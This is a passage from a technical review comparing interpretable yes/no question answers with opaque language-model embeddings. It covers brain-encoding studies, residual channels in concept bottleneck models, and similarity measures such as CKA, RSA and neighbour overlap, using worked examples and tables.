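Weights of 2.83 and 1.41 on the new inputs give the same predictions. The sum of squared weights is 10 in both cases, so the ridge regression penalty is the same too. The score therefore supports the 35 questions as a group, but it doesn't show whether any voxel responds to the property that a particular question names. Nastase also wonders what it means that visual areas have positive weights for questions about texture and introspection when people are only listening.

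Singh and colleagues have some evidence that doesn't depend on the score. They wrote two hours of new stories in which each paragraph emphasises one of the 35 properties, and measured one listener's responses, though for some questions they reused responses from an earlier experiment. For 33 questions, the map of responses correlated positively with the map of weights, but the average correlation was only 0.16. In the 1 per cent of voxels that the model predicts best, the average was 0.43, and the correlation was significant for eight questions. They also matched 27 questions to maps from Neurosynth, an automated summary of published brain studies, and 26 of the correlations were positive, with an average of 0.17. The weight maps contain real information, but most are far from precise.

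### Which way the choices push the gap

Nastase generally believes the results and would accept that the 35 questions do as well as the embedding and are easier to interpret. He doubts the stronger claim that they do better *because* they are interpretable. He comments on choices that could make the embedding look worse than it is, although he doesn't expect any of these choices to change the results dramatically. Singh and colleagues don't seem to have published a reply.

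| Choice | Likely effect on the gap | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging over listeners and voxels | Can hide opposite results | Report each listener and a map of the differences |
| Predicting 100 components | May make it too small | Fit the voxels directly |
| Ten words of context | Makes it too small if the question is how well language models can do | Give both representations more text |
| Averaging repeated hearings of the test stories | May make it too small | Score the first hearing alone |
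| Choosing questions on all the training data | Makes it too small for small samples | Choose again within each sample |
| Comparing 35 answers with a full embedding | Makes it too small when data are scarce | Reduce the embedding to 35 numbers |
| Fitting no joint model | Leaves it unchanged, but hides what each side adds | Fit both together, with a penalty for each |
| Adding sound features to the questions only | Makes it too small | Add them to both |

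A measured gap that is too small may be negative even when the true gap is zero or positive. These effects don't necessarily add together, because several of them arise from the same difficulty of fitting thousands of inputs to noisy data.

According to Nastase, the supplementary maps show that the LLaMA embedding predicts brain responses clearly better than the questions in the third listener, while the questions do better in the other two. The eight-delay results from the earlier study show the same pattern. The third listener also has the highest correlations with every representation, so the embedding seems to do best where the brain data are cleanest. With so few people, adding one more listener like the third can change which representation does better on average. Even if all three listeners agreed, a two-sided sign test, which counts only which representation predicts better in each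 listener, would give a p-value of 0.25. With eight listeners, all eight must agree for the p-value to fall below 0.05.

The models predict 100 patterns, or components, and each voxel's prediction is a mixture of them. If the penalty λ is the same throughout, this gives the same result as predicting the voxels directly and then deleting whatever lies outside the 100 components. In a review, Nastase asks how much of the variance the components capture. If they capture 90 per cent of a voxel's variance, no prediction made from them can correlate with that voxel above about 0.95. If they capture 40 per cent, the limit is about 0.63. Both representations face this limit, but the one that could have predicted more of the deleted part loses more, and that is more likely to be the embedding because it is larger. The compression might also help the embedding by deleting some of its noisy predictions,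 so it isn't certain which representation benefits overall. The only direct evidence comes from the second listener, for whom the questions' lead over LLaMA disappears when the comparison covers all voxels instead of the 100 components.

A language model normally uses everything it has read so far, but here it gets only ten words, which may begin in the middle of a sentence. Nastase calls this a handicap, though he doesn't expect longer context to help much. Whether it is unfair depends on what one wants to measure. Giving the questions and the embedding the same ten words is right for measuring what the questions miss, but the model should get its usual context if the goal is to find out whether 35 questions can replace it in brain research. Four regressions could settle both issues, testing the questions and the embedding with short and long text. If longer text improved only the embedding,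 the questions would be missing something that depends on the wider story.

The listeners heard each test story five or ten times, and the test data are averages over these hearings. Averaging reduces noise, but it also weakens responses that occur only when a story is new, such as surprise or the effort of working out what is going on. These responses may depend more on context than on the simple properties the questions cover. Testing on the first hearing alone would lower the correlations for both representations, so the two should be compared within each condition.

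### Is it the questions or the number 35?

The five-story result raises a more basic problem because it compares 35 questions with a LLaMA-2 7B embedding of 4,096 numbers. In the earlier study, a story has about 335 time points, so five stories have about 1,700. With four delays, the questions become 140 regression inputs, with about 12 time points per input. The embedding becomes 16,384 inputs, or nearly ten per time point. Almost any 35 sensible features would have an advantage with so little data.

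The 35 questions may also have benefited from data that the five-story test was supposed to exclude. As Nastase understands the method, Singh and colleagues chose them using the full training set and then reused them for the smaller samples. The regression was fitted to 75 minutes of recordings, but they chose its inputs using 20 hours from each of three people. Someone with only five stories would probably choose a worse list. The five new listeners are a partial safeguard, because their brain responses didn't influence the choice. Their results show that the questions transfer to other people, but not that 75 minutes of data are enough to find them.

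The *dimension-matched control* separates the effect of size from that of readability. It reduces the embedding to 35 numbers, using the same training data that selected the questions, and repeats the comparison. If the reduced embedding predicts as well as the questions on five stories, the questions' advantage came from their small number. If the questions still predict better, they capture content that is hard to extract from the embedding with so little data.

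Nastase suggests reducing the embedding with the elastic net procedure, which would keep 35 of its original coordinates. But an embedding usually spreads each property over many coordinates, so any 35 of them may do badly even if 35 well-chosen combinations of coordinates would do well. A stricter control would use the training data to learn the 35 combinations that best predict brain responses.

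Such combinations may well exist. *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* (2026) reports that a low-rank space, built from relatively few combinations of an embedding's coordinates, captures the linear relation between LLM and brain activity. Ordinary PCA on the embedding might miss these combinations because it finds the directions in which texts vary most, which need not be the ones that predict brain responses. If a few combinations are enough, most of the embedding's dimensions only made the regression harder in the comparison with the 35 questions.

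In *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, Lepori (2026) splits the embedding into features that are easier to interpret and are each active for only a few texts. The features that best explain brain responses tend to capture the most general information in the language model. This is consistent with the success of a short list of broad questions, and it suggests that such lists may work unusually well for predicting fMRI responses to stories.

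### What a joint model would add

Only the banded joint fit that Nastase asks for in a review can show whether the questions and LLaMA predict the same part of the response. If LLaMA added nothing to the predictions from the 35 questions, that would support replacing LLaMA with the questions much more strongly than any lead in average score could. Kolling and Toneva's partition with 65 rated properties gives some reason to doubt that LLaMA would add nothing, although their embedding had the advantage of a longer context.

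Mesgarani (2026), in *Interpretable embeddings of speech explain and enhance the brain encoding performance*, ran this kind of test on speech. The opaque embeddings came from three models that process sound, and the readable features covered acoustics, speech sounds, grammar and meaning. The brain data were recorded inside the skull while people listened to a podcast. The readable features accounted for most of what the opaque models predicted. But the opaque models also contained information about meaning that the lower-level speech features didn't explain, and the amount of this information grew with model size and context length. The features didn't include yes/no questions, so the result for the 35 questions could differ.

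### Electrodes on the brain's surface

Singh and colleagues also tested their questions on electrocorticography (ECoG), which records electrical activity from electrodes on the brain's surface. ECoG follows changes within a fraction of a second, while each fMRI image blends the responses to several seconds of speech. Nine people, with 1,268 electrodes in total, listened to the same 30-minute podcast. The team computed answers to each of the 35 questions for the current word, the last 1.5 seconds and the last 3 seconds, which gave 105 features. They then added *spectral features*, which describe the sound itself.

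The abstract claims that the 35-question model outperforms existing baselines on both fMRI and ECoG, and Microsoft's project page adds "even black-box models". The results section makes a weaker claim, that the questions and spectral features together "roughly matched" an embedding from GPT-2 XL, a 2019 language model, at many of the time lags between word and response. It gives no numerical ECoG correlations.

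Nastase points out that the questions alone do poorly on ECoG, about as badly as simple grammatical features and context-free word vectors. The spectral features must therefore account for much of the combined score. They describe sound, which text embeddings don't receive, so comparing the combined model with GPT-2 XL alone pits a model with audio information against one without it. His review also mentions LLaMA results that the August 2025 preprint doesn't describe, which suggests that he read a later version. In those results, LLaMA outperforms the questions, and adding spectral features improves it only slightly.

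The choice of electrodes may also favour the questions. For the detailed comparison, Singh and colleagues kept 166 electrodes, selected by each electrode's lowest score across the models. This tends to exclude electrodes that only the language model predicts well, where the gap would be largest. However, the 35 questions were selected to predict fMRI, which puts them at a disadvantage on ECoG. A fair test of how well questions can predict ECoG would select them again from all 606, using part of the podcast for selection and the rest for testing.

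It is unclear why LLaMA embeddings predict ECoG better than the yes/no questions do but predict fMRI worse. Singh and colleagues, as quoted in the review, attribute this to ECoG depending more on speech sounds and acoustics, which questions about a transcript can't capture. Nastase replies that LLaMA and GPT embeddings, which also come from the transcript, predict ECoG better than the spectral features do. He suspects that fMRI is insensitive to such details and that ECoG has a better signal-to-noise ratio.

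Noise in the test data can't explain the reversal by itself, because it shrinks both correlations by the same proportion. Suppose the embedding captures 50 per cent of the reproducible signal and the questions 40 per cent. If that signal makes up 4 per cent of the measured variance, the correlations are 0.141 and 0.126. If it makes up 40 per cent, they are 0.447 and 0.400. The gap triples, but the embedding leads by 12 per cent both times. Noise in the training data can put the questions ahead, because it harms a regression with thousands of inputs more than one with a few dozen. The blending of several seconds in each fMRI image could have the same effect, since it averages out details about single words and leaves the general topic, which broad questions capture well. If either explanation is right, a small or negative gap on fMRI reflects the measurement as much as the questions, and better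 brain recordings should make the gap larger.

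## Training a model with a channel for what the questions leave out

The LLaMA embedding in the brain studies existed before anyone chose the 35 questions, so it repeats much of what they say. A *residual channel* is an embedding trained to complement a set of answers. The model has three parts:

1. One part answers the named questions about a text.
2. Another part turns the same text into a few extra numbers that have no names.
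3. A predictor takes the answers and the extra numbers together and predicts the target.

Training adjusts the channel's extra numbers only to improve the prediction. If 20 questions about hospital records predict readmission with 70 per cent accuracy, and the questions and the channel together reach 78 per cent, the 8-point difference may not measure how much information the questions miss. Most of this research extends concept bottleneck models for images, which use concepts such as "has black wings" instead of questions.

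### Why the channel can exaggerate the gap

Nothing in this design keeps the channel from repeating the answers. Suppose the target Y is simply the answer a to one question, coded as 1 or −1 and equally often each, and the channel r has learned to copy a. The predictor

w × a + (1 − w) × r

is then perfect for every w, so training has no reason to prefer the answer over its copy. To see how much the channel contributes, researchers often *scramble* it, which means giving each text the channel values of another text. After scrambling, R² is

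1 − 2 × (1 − w)².

It stays at 1 with w = 1, falls to 0.5 with w = 0.5, and falls to −1 with w = 0. The channel can therefore appear to contribute anything from nothing to more than the total, even though the answer misses nothing.

A safer measure is the *gain*, the accuracy of the full model minus that of a model trained on the answers alone. In this example it is zero for every w. But the gain can exaggerate what the questions miss too. If the answerer makes mistakes, the channel can supply the correct answers to questions already in the set, and the gain will include the resulting improvement in accuracy.

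Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, take a different approach. They train a small network to guess the channel's values from the concepts alone, and compare two log losses. L_text is the loss when the channel reads the input, and L_guess is the loss when the guesses replace it. Their *completeness score* is

C = I(Y;A) ÷ I(Y;A,X) ≈ (H(Y) − L_guess) ÷ (H(Y) − L_text),

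where X is the whole input and A the true concepts. With an entropy of 1 bit, an L_text of 0.5 and an L_guess of 0.6, the concepts hold 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 80 per cent of the available information. A channel that only copies the concepts is perfectly guessable and gives a score of 1, as it should. The score is still built from the difference between two fitted losses, so it can err in either direction.

### Three ways to reduce the overlap

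Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models*, tested whether one can train the overlap away. They compared a plain channel with three remedies:

- A *correlation penalty* adds the squared covariances between concepts and channel coordinates to the training loss.
- *Whitening* transforms the concepts and the channel so that all their coordinates become nearly uncorrelated.
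- A *mutual-information penalty* uses a second network that tries to predict the channel from the concepts, and penalises the channel for being predictable.

The first two remedies detect only linear dependence. Suppose a channel coordinate is 1 when two independent, evenly split answers differ and 0 when they agree. It is uncorrelated with each answer, even though the two answers together determine it. The printed formula for the correlation penalty also skips pairs in which the concept and the channel coordinate have the same index, so, taken literally, it lets coordinate 1 copy concept 1 without penalty.

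The tests used three image collections. For CIFAR-100, the model names one of 100 classes, and the concepts are 20 broader categories of five classes each, so even perfect concepts allow only 20 per cent accuracy. For CUB, it identifies 200 bird species from their visible features. Zabounidis and colleagues used CUB twice, once with the original noisy labels for each photograph and once with labels cleaned by a majority vote within each species. The cleaned labels make the concepts sufficient for the task. OAI consists of knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and its concepts are also sufficient.

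The table shows the gain from the plain channel and the accuracy lost by scrambling each type of channel, in percentage points calculated from the reported averages over three training runs:

| Dataset | Gain, plain channel | Scrambling loss, plain | Correlation penalty | Whitening | Mutual-information penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 49 | 58 | 58 | 58 | 49 |
| CUB, noisy concepts | 29 | 74 | 74 | 75 | 68 |
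| CUB, cleaned concepts | 4 | 75 | 63 | 57 | 32 |
| OAI | 3 | 26 | 15 | 15 | 1 |

On the cleaned CUB data, scrambling the plain channel cuts accuracy from 79 to 4 per cent. This drop greatly overstates the gap, because a model without a channel, using only the concepts, reaches 75 per cent. Scrambling the concepts instead lowers the plain model's accuracy by only 4 points, because the channel already contains most of their information.

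The mutual-information penalty reduces the overlap most on all four versions. It nearly eliminates the overlap on OAI, and on CIFAR-100 the scrambling loss falls to 49 points, which equals the gain. On the cleaned CUB data it helps a great deal, but the scrambling loss is still 32 points, far above the gain. It has little effect on the noisy CUB data.

The penalty also lowers ordinary accuracy by 3 points on both versions of CUB and by 5 on OAI, where the penalised model does slightly worse than the one without a channel. A channel under a strong penalty can therefore make the gap look too small.

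### Measuring how much a model relies on the channel

Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, object that a channel without any overlap can still dominate the predictions, so reducing the overlap is not enough to make a model interpretable. They measure reliance directly with the *Sidechannel Independence Score* (SIS):

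1. Predict a label for each input in the usual way.
2. Replace the channel with a value that is the same for all inputs, such as its average over the training data, and predict again.
3. Report the share of inputs for which the two labels agree.

If 850 of 1,000 labels agree, the score is 85 per cent. Training can also include a penalty for the difference between the two sets of predicted probabilities. A stronger penalty makes the predictions depend more on the concepts.

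They tried five model designs on CelebA, a collection of 200,000 celebrity photographs, and on the task of adding two handwritten digits. Models trained only for accuracy had low scores, even on the digit task, where the concepts name both numbers and the channel has nothing to add. With the penalty, flexible predictors solved the digit task without relying on the channel. Linear predictors could be accurate or independent of the channel but not both, because finding the sum from yes/no concepts requires combining answers in ways that a linear predictor can't.

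Debot and Marra present most results as curves. In one of their few exact comparisons, a linear predictor on CelebA reached 84.94 per cent accuracy without the penalty and 84.75 per cent with it. The penalty lowered accuracy by 0.19 points, but it shifted the predictor's largest weights for "young" to attributes such as grey hair, when many had been on unnamed channel coordinates.

Debot and Marra say that a score of 60 per cent on 1,000 inputs has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 58 to 62, but the inequality they cite gives about 55.7 to 64.3. An interval as narrow as theirs would need about 4,600 inputs. Agreement can be high by chance. If 90 per cent of texts have the label "no", a model that ignores the answers and gets every label from the channel may output "no" for every text once the channel is held fixed, and so score 90 per cent.

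SIS can be low even when the completeness score is 1. If the channel copies the concepts and the predictor uses only the copy, no information is missing, but the concepts themselves play no part in the prediction. Completeness is the relevant score for measuring what a question set misses, while SIS is relevant for deciding whether the answers explain a model's predictions.

### Correcting an answer by hand

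*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to eliminate all unnamed information is a mistake, because when the concepts are incomplete, an accurate model must get the missing information from somewhere. The paper instead proposes adding a training loss for predictions made with all concepts set to their true values, so that the predictor responds when a person corrects a concept.

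Trained this way with only 22 of CUB's concepts, a model with 500 unnamed coordinates reached 73.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 47.6 per cent for the concepts alone. Its predictor also used the concepts much as the simpler model did. For each species, the two models shared an average of 4.3 of their five largest weights, about as many as two runs of the simpler model share. Without the extra loss, the two models shared an average of 2.0.

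Correcting a concept usually leaves the channel unchanged, so the channel may still support the old answer. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by modelling the concepts and the channel as one joint Gaussian distribution. For each input, a network predicts a mean for every concept and channel coordinate, and a covariance for every pair. Values drawn from this distribution are *logits*, which a standard function turns into probabilities (a logit of 0 means 0.5). The model uses these probabilities to draw a 0 or 1 for each coordinate, then passes the results to a linear predictor.

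When a person corrects a concept to "yes", its logit moves to a high value taken from the training data, the 95th percentile of that concept's predictions. For one concept and one channel coordinate, the channel's mean then changes to

μ_r + (covariance ÷ variance of the concept) × (corrected logit − μ_c).

Suppose the concept's mean μ_c is −1, the channel's mean μ_r is 0.2, both variances are 1 and the covariance is 0.6. Correcting the concept to a logit of 2 moves the channel's mean to 0.2 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.0. The probability that this channel coordinate is 1, computed at the mean, rises from 0.55 to 0.88. The channel's variance falls from 1 to 0.64 because the correction removes some of the uncertainty. If the covariance were zero, the correction would not change the channel's mean or variance.

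Marcou and colleagues tested the model, with a channel of 20 coordinates, on CUB and on AwA2, a collection of photographs of 50 kinds of animal. They used the full concept sets and much smaller ones. These are the accuracies in per cent before any corrections:

| Model | CUB, 112 concepts | CUB, 22 concepts | AwA2, 85 concepts | AwA2, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Gaussian, concepts only | 71.3 | 49.0 | 91.9 | 68.4 |
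| Joint Gaussian with channel | 71.8 | 68.2 | 92.8 | 91.8 |
| Opaque network | 68.6 | 64.8 | 92.9 | 92.5 |
| Linear predictor on true concepts | 100 | 84.9 | 100 | 76.2 |

The gain is below 1 point when the concepts are complete and 19 and 23 points after most of them are removed, as it should be if it measures missing content.

The last row shows that the two large gains have different explanations. On AwA2, the model with the channel scores 16 points higher than the true values of the nine concepts do, so the channel must supply something that these concepts don't cover. On CUB, the true values of the 22 concepts would predict far better than the model with the channel does, although they have an unfair advantage because CUB's labels describe the species and may include features that a photograph doesn't show. Much of the 19-point gain on CUB could therefore come from compensating for wrongly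 predicted concepts. With all 22 concepts corrected, the model exceeds 90 per cent, at least 5 points more than the true concepts achieve alone. This difference is a better estimate of what the 22 concepts miss than the 19-point gain is.

The size of the channel also matters. With 500 coordinates and no extra loss for corrected concepts, correcting the concepts barely changed the accuracy. With the loss, correcting them improved accuracy about equally at both sizes.

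The covariances don't measure the overlap, because they describe only the uncertainty about a single input. Marcou and colleagues note that the predicted means of a concept and a channel coordinate can rise and fall together from one input to the next while their covariance stays small, so a covariance near zero doesn't rule out copying.

### What carries over to questions about text

The overlap problem isn't specific to images, and some text methods make it worse. In CQG-MBQA, for example, classifiers on a frozen embedding produce the answers, so a channel that reads the same embedding can recompute every answer exactly. The effect sizes are less likely to carry over to text, because bird species have fixed lists of features and most text targets do not. Training on corrected concepts also requires correct answers, but a text question set often has only a language model's answers.

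The joint Gaussian suits only short question lists. For 35 questions and 20 channel coordinates, it needs 1,540 variances and covariances per text, and doubling both numbers roughly quadruples the total.

The closest text equivalent is Steerling-8B, a language model trained with named concepts built in (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*). According to Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B*, the model splits its internal state into about 33,000 named concepts, about 100,000 concepts learned without labels, and a residual. Madsen and colleagues report that training such models with more computing power shifts more of the prediction from the residual to the concepts. But even a very small residual wouldn't show that the named concepts miss little, because the 100,000 learned concepts can also carry unnamed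 content.

Fitting separate regressions on frozen representations, as in variance partitioning, avoids much of this problem. In the copying example, adding the copy r to the answer a leaves R² at 1 no matter how the weights are divided between them, so the embedding's unique variance is zero. The regressions also take little compute to repeat. They leave the answers unchanged, whereas a channel trained together with the answerer can alter them, which is why Zabounidis and colleagues kept the target's training signal from reaching the concepts.

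A trained channel works better when a linear regression can't use the missing content, or when the chosen embedding has lost it. But it needs enough labelled texts, and with the 79 or 82 stories in the brain data it would probably overfit. A compromise is to train the channel on a frozen embedding, so that it can extract nonlinear patterns but can't recover anything the embedding lacks.

A fair test of a channel needs three models, each trained separately on the same fixed answers. The first uses the answers alone, the second adds a channel that reads only the answers, and the third adds a channel that reads the text. If their held-out log losses are 0.70, 0.66 and 0.58 bits, the first 0.04 bits of improvement came from combining the answers more flexibly. The remaining 0.08 bits came from information in the text that the answers didn't supply, either because no question covers it or because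 the answerer got a question wrong.

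## Comparing the geometry of answers and embeddings

Regressions and residual channels need a target and enough labelled texts. Without a target, we can still check whether texts that are close together in the embedding also have similar answers. This comparison of *geometry* needs only the texts and their two representations. We can use it to find texts that have nearly identical answers but are far apart in the embedding, though we can't use it to determine whether the difference matters for any particular purpose.

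### Four measures

The answers form a table A with one row per text and one column per question, and the embeddings form a table Z whose rows correspond to the same texts.

*Representational similarity analysis* (RSA), a method from neuroscience, correlates two tables of distances:

1. Compute the distance between every pair of texts from their answers.
2. Compute the distance between every pair from their embeddings.
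3. Take each pair once, which gives two lists of n(n − 1) ÷ 2 distances for n texts.
4. Compute the Spearman correlation between the lists.

*Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (2025) compares the distances between 180 concepts in language models with the distances between them in brain regions. It defines distance as 1 − r, where r is the correlation between two concepts' vectors. The 180 concepts form 16,110 pairs, but each concept appears in 179 of them, so a significance test that treats the pairs as independent will give p-values that are far too small.

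*Linear centred kernel alignment* (CKA) first subtracts each column's average. It is then

CKA = ‖ZᵀA‖² ÷ (‖AᵀA‖ × ‖ZᵀZ‖),

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries of M. The entries of ZᵀA are proportional to the covariances between embedding coordinates and questions. CKA runs from 0 to 1. As Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) show in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, one gets the same number by comparing two tables of dot products between texts, so CKA is a close relative of RSA.

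*Neighbour overlap* finds the k nearest neighbours of each text in both spaces:

overlap = average over texts of (number of shared neighbours ÷ k).

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) used it to compare image and language models, after CKA had shown only a very weak trend.

*Reconstruction R²* comes from a linear regression that predicts every embedding coordinate from the answers:

R² = 1 − (sum of all squared errors) ÷ (sum of all squared entries of the centred Z).

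Predicting A from Z gives a different R² than predicting Z from A, so one must state the direction. R² should be computed on held-out texts.

All four measures deliberately ignore some differences. Rotating the embedding mixes its coordinates but preserves all distances, and nobody can interpret the original coordinates anyway.

| Measure | Changes that don't affect it | What it can overlook |
|---|---|---|
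| RSA | Rotating the embedding or scaling it uniformly, with Euclidean or cosine distance | Directions along which texts differ little |
| Linear CKA | Rotating the embedding or scaling it uniformly | The same small directions, even more strongly |
| Neighbour overlap | Any change that preserves who is near whom | Everything beyond the k nearest texts |
| Reconstruction R² | Rescaling or recombining the questions without losing any | Small directions of the embedding |

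RSA is unaffected by rotation only if its distance measure is too, as *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) states. The 1 − r distance is affected, because r depends on the average of a vector's coordinates, which rotation can change.

### Eight notes and three facts

Suppose eight hospital notes cover all combinations of three independent facts: whether the patient is over 65, has diabetes and lives alone. We code each fact as 1 or −1. The question set contains one question about age and one about diabetes. The embedding has one coordinate for each fact, and the coordinate for living alone is multiplied by s.

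The diagonal of AᵀA is (8, 8), that of ZᵀZ is (8, 8, 8s²), and ZᵀA contains two 8s. All other entries are zero, so

CKA = 128 ÷ (√128 × √(128 + 64s⁴)) = 1 ÷ √(1 + s⁴/2).

A regression on the answers recovers the first two coordinates and nothing of the third, which gives a reconstruction R² of 2 ÷ (2 + s²). The other measures follow from the 28 pairs of notes:

| | s = 0.1 | s = 1 | s = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
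| Linear CKA | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.16 |
| RSA, Euclidean distance | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.24 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 1, ties broken at random | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| R² of Z from A | 0.995 | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| R² of A from Z | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Missing information, target "lives alone" | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Missing information, target "over 65" | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

When s is 0.1, CKA is almost exactly 1, even though one can tell who lives alone from the embedding and can't tell at all from the answers. When s is 3, CKA is only 0.16, even though the answers predict perfectly who is over 65. The missing information is the same in every column because rescaling a coordinate doesn't change what one can learn from it.

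RSA does slightly better than CKA at s = 0.1 because it uses ranks, and even a tiny third coordinate separates pairs that are equally far apart in the answers. However, a score of 0.91 would still look like excellent agreement.

Standardising the embedding's coordinates would make s irrelevant here, but in real embeddings it also enlarges coordinates that contain mostly noise. Kornblith and colleagues argue that scale is worth keeping because networks trained from different starting points develop similar large directions, and because training is sensitive to scale. They tested the measures on ten copies of an image network by looking for each layer's counterpart in the other copies. Linear CKA found the right layer 99.3 per cent of the time and linear regression 45.4 per cent. This is good evidence that CKA can match layers across networks of the same design, but the test doesn't involve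 a task that depends on a small direction.

Ridge regression penalises small-scale coordinates more heavily, so with few texts it may overlook the same direction that CKA does.

### More dimensions than texts

Completely unrelated tables can have a high CKA. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for random data, which for m questions, d embedding coordinates and n texts becomes

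chance CKA ≈ √(m ÷ (m + n + 1)) × √(d ÷ (d + n + 1)).

CQG-MBQA has 9,614 questions, and its encoder produces 1,024 coordinates. If the answers and coordinates were all independent random numbers, CKA would be about 0.95 with 100 texts, 0.68 with 1,000 and 0.21 with 10,000. In practice, questions overlap and coordinates are correlated, so they behave like fewer independent ones, and the CKA expected by chance is usually lower. We can measure it by shuffling the embeddings across texts and computing CKA again.

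When Murphy and colleagues compared brain responses to pictures with two image networks, shuffling the pictures barely changed the standard CKA, so most of the apparent similarity did not depend on which pictures people saw. A debiased CKA, which can range from −1 to 1, was about zero for the shuffled data. For the correctly matched data, it was slightly positive with fMRI and still about zero with magnetoencephalography, which records the brain's magnetic fields.

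Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, use shuffling to correct any similarity measure. They compute the score for many shuffles, set a threshold that few shuffled scores exceed, and rescale the real score so the threshold becomes 0 and perfect similarity stays at 1. If the threshold is 0.70, a raw CKA of 0.76 becomes (0.76 − 0.70) ÷ (1 − 0.70) = 0.20.

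Neighbour overlap needs less correction. If there are no ties, its chance level is k ÷ (n − 1) for k neighbours among n texts, however many questions there are. For ten neighbours among 1,000 texts, that is about 0.01. When Gröger and colleagues corrected earlier comparisons of image and language models, the rise in CKA with model size largely disappeared, but the overlap between the models' neighbours remained. The distances to those neighbours did not match across models. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) explores this contrast with versions of the measures that take distance into account.

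Reporting only the best of many language model layers also inflates the score. One can correct for this by repeating the whole search on each shuffle and comparing the best real score with the best score from each shuffle.

### Dominant directions and repeated questions

In CKA, a direction's influence grows with the square of its variance. Suppose an embedding has one direction with a variance of 100, which reflects the length of the text, and 999 others with a variance of 1. A single graded answer that captures length perfectly has a CKA with this embedding of

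100 ÷ √(100² + 999) = 0.95.

The single question has a reconstruction R² of 100 ÷ 1,099, or 9 per cent. It therefore leaves 91 per cent of the embedding's variance unexplained, even though the CKA is high enough to suggest that it captures nearly the whole embedding.

Something similar seems to happen with real data. *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models* (2025) attributes much of the RSA agreement between language models and people's judgements of words to concreteness, which is how far a word refers to something one can see or touch. A question set that covered little besides concreteness might therefore get a fairly high RSA score.

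Repeated questions also distort the comparison, because duplicating features changes both CKA and RSA (*Contravariance Theory*, 2026). In the hospital example with s = 1, asking the age question ten times lowers CKA from 0.82 to 0.63, while the reconstruction R² stays at 0.67. Automatically written question sets often contain near-duplicates, so a change in CKA after pruning doesn't necessarily mean that the answers lost information.

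### Answers that are mostly "no"

The choice of distance is harder for yes/no answers than for embeddings. Take 1,000 questions and two pairs of hospital notes:

| Pair | "Yes" answers | Shared "yes" answers | Cosine similarity | Differing answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two long notes, same illness | 50 and 50 | 15 | 0.30 | 70 |
| Two short notes, different illnesses | 4 and 4 | 0 | 0.00 | 8 |

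Euclidean distance, the square root of the number of differing answers, makes the unrelated short notes look much closer than the related long ones. The short notes agree on 992 questions only because neither mentions most of the topics. Cosine similarity ignores shared "no" answers and correctly rates the long notes as more similar.

However, questions that are too general easily inflate cosine similarity. If ten questions get a "yes" for every text, and each text has ten other "yes" answers that no other text shares, every pair has a similarity of 10 ÷ 20 = 0.5. Subtracting each question's share of "yes" answers first removes this effect and makes a rare shared "yes" count for more than a common one.

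*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) uses Spearman correlation to compare vectors, partly because outliers can distort cosine similarity. For yes/no answers, Spearman and Pearson correlation give the same value, because a vector of 1s and 0s has only two ranks.

Short question lists also produce many ties. In the earlier example with 35 questions and 5,210 documents, about 865 documents get only "no" answers. Their cosine similarity with any document is undefined because it requires dividing by zero. With Euclidean distance, each has about 864 neighbours at distance zero. Even if a document's ten nearest neighbours in the embedding all belong to this group, breaking the ties at random will recover about 1 per cent of those ten on average.

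*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) defines neighbour overlap with a fixed tie-breaking rule, which can affect the result for answer vectors. If ties go to the text that comes first in the file and the file is sorted by topic, some of the measured overlap may come from the sorting. Breaking ties at random and averaging over several runs avoids this.

### The size of the collection

The neighbour overlap between two representations can depend heavily on the size of the collection. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) compared an image model with a language model on pictures and their captions. With ten neighbours, the overlap fell from 0.135 among 1,024 pairs to 0.008 among 15 million. In a small collection, both models may pick the same neighbour because nothing closer is available. The overlap between two models of the same kind stayed stable as the collection grew,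 so a larger collection doesn't always reduce it.

This could make a question set look better than it is. A sample of 1,000 texts contains no text from most of CQG-MBQA's 5,000 clusters, so a text's nearest neighbours usually come from other clusters and can be found from broad topics alone. A high overlap in such a sample would be weak evidence of good retrieval, which depends on telling apart texts within a cluster. It is safer to report the overlap for several values of k and several collection sizes.

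### Studies of named features

No study appears to directly compare a question set's answers with an opaque embedding using any of these four measures. Similarity benchmarks instead compare each representation with human ratings. The closest studies use single properties or supervised concepts.

*Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) correlates the similarities between prompts inside a language model with a table that contains a 1 for each pair of prompts that illustrate the same concept and a 0 for every other pair. This is close to RSA with a single question. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) converts linguistic features into distance tables and tracks how well a model's word embeddings match those tables during training.

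*Probing the contents of semantic representations from text, behavior, and brain data* (2024) found an average RSA correlation of 0.41 between different word representations learned from text, compared with 0.20 between text and human behaviour. A correlation of 0.4 between answers and an embedding isn't poor if two opaque embeddings correlate only that much with each other. Any comparison should therefore include a second opaque embedding as a reference.

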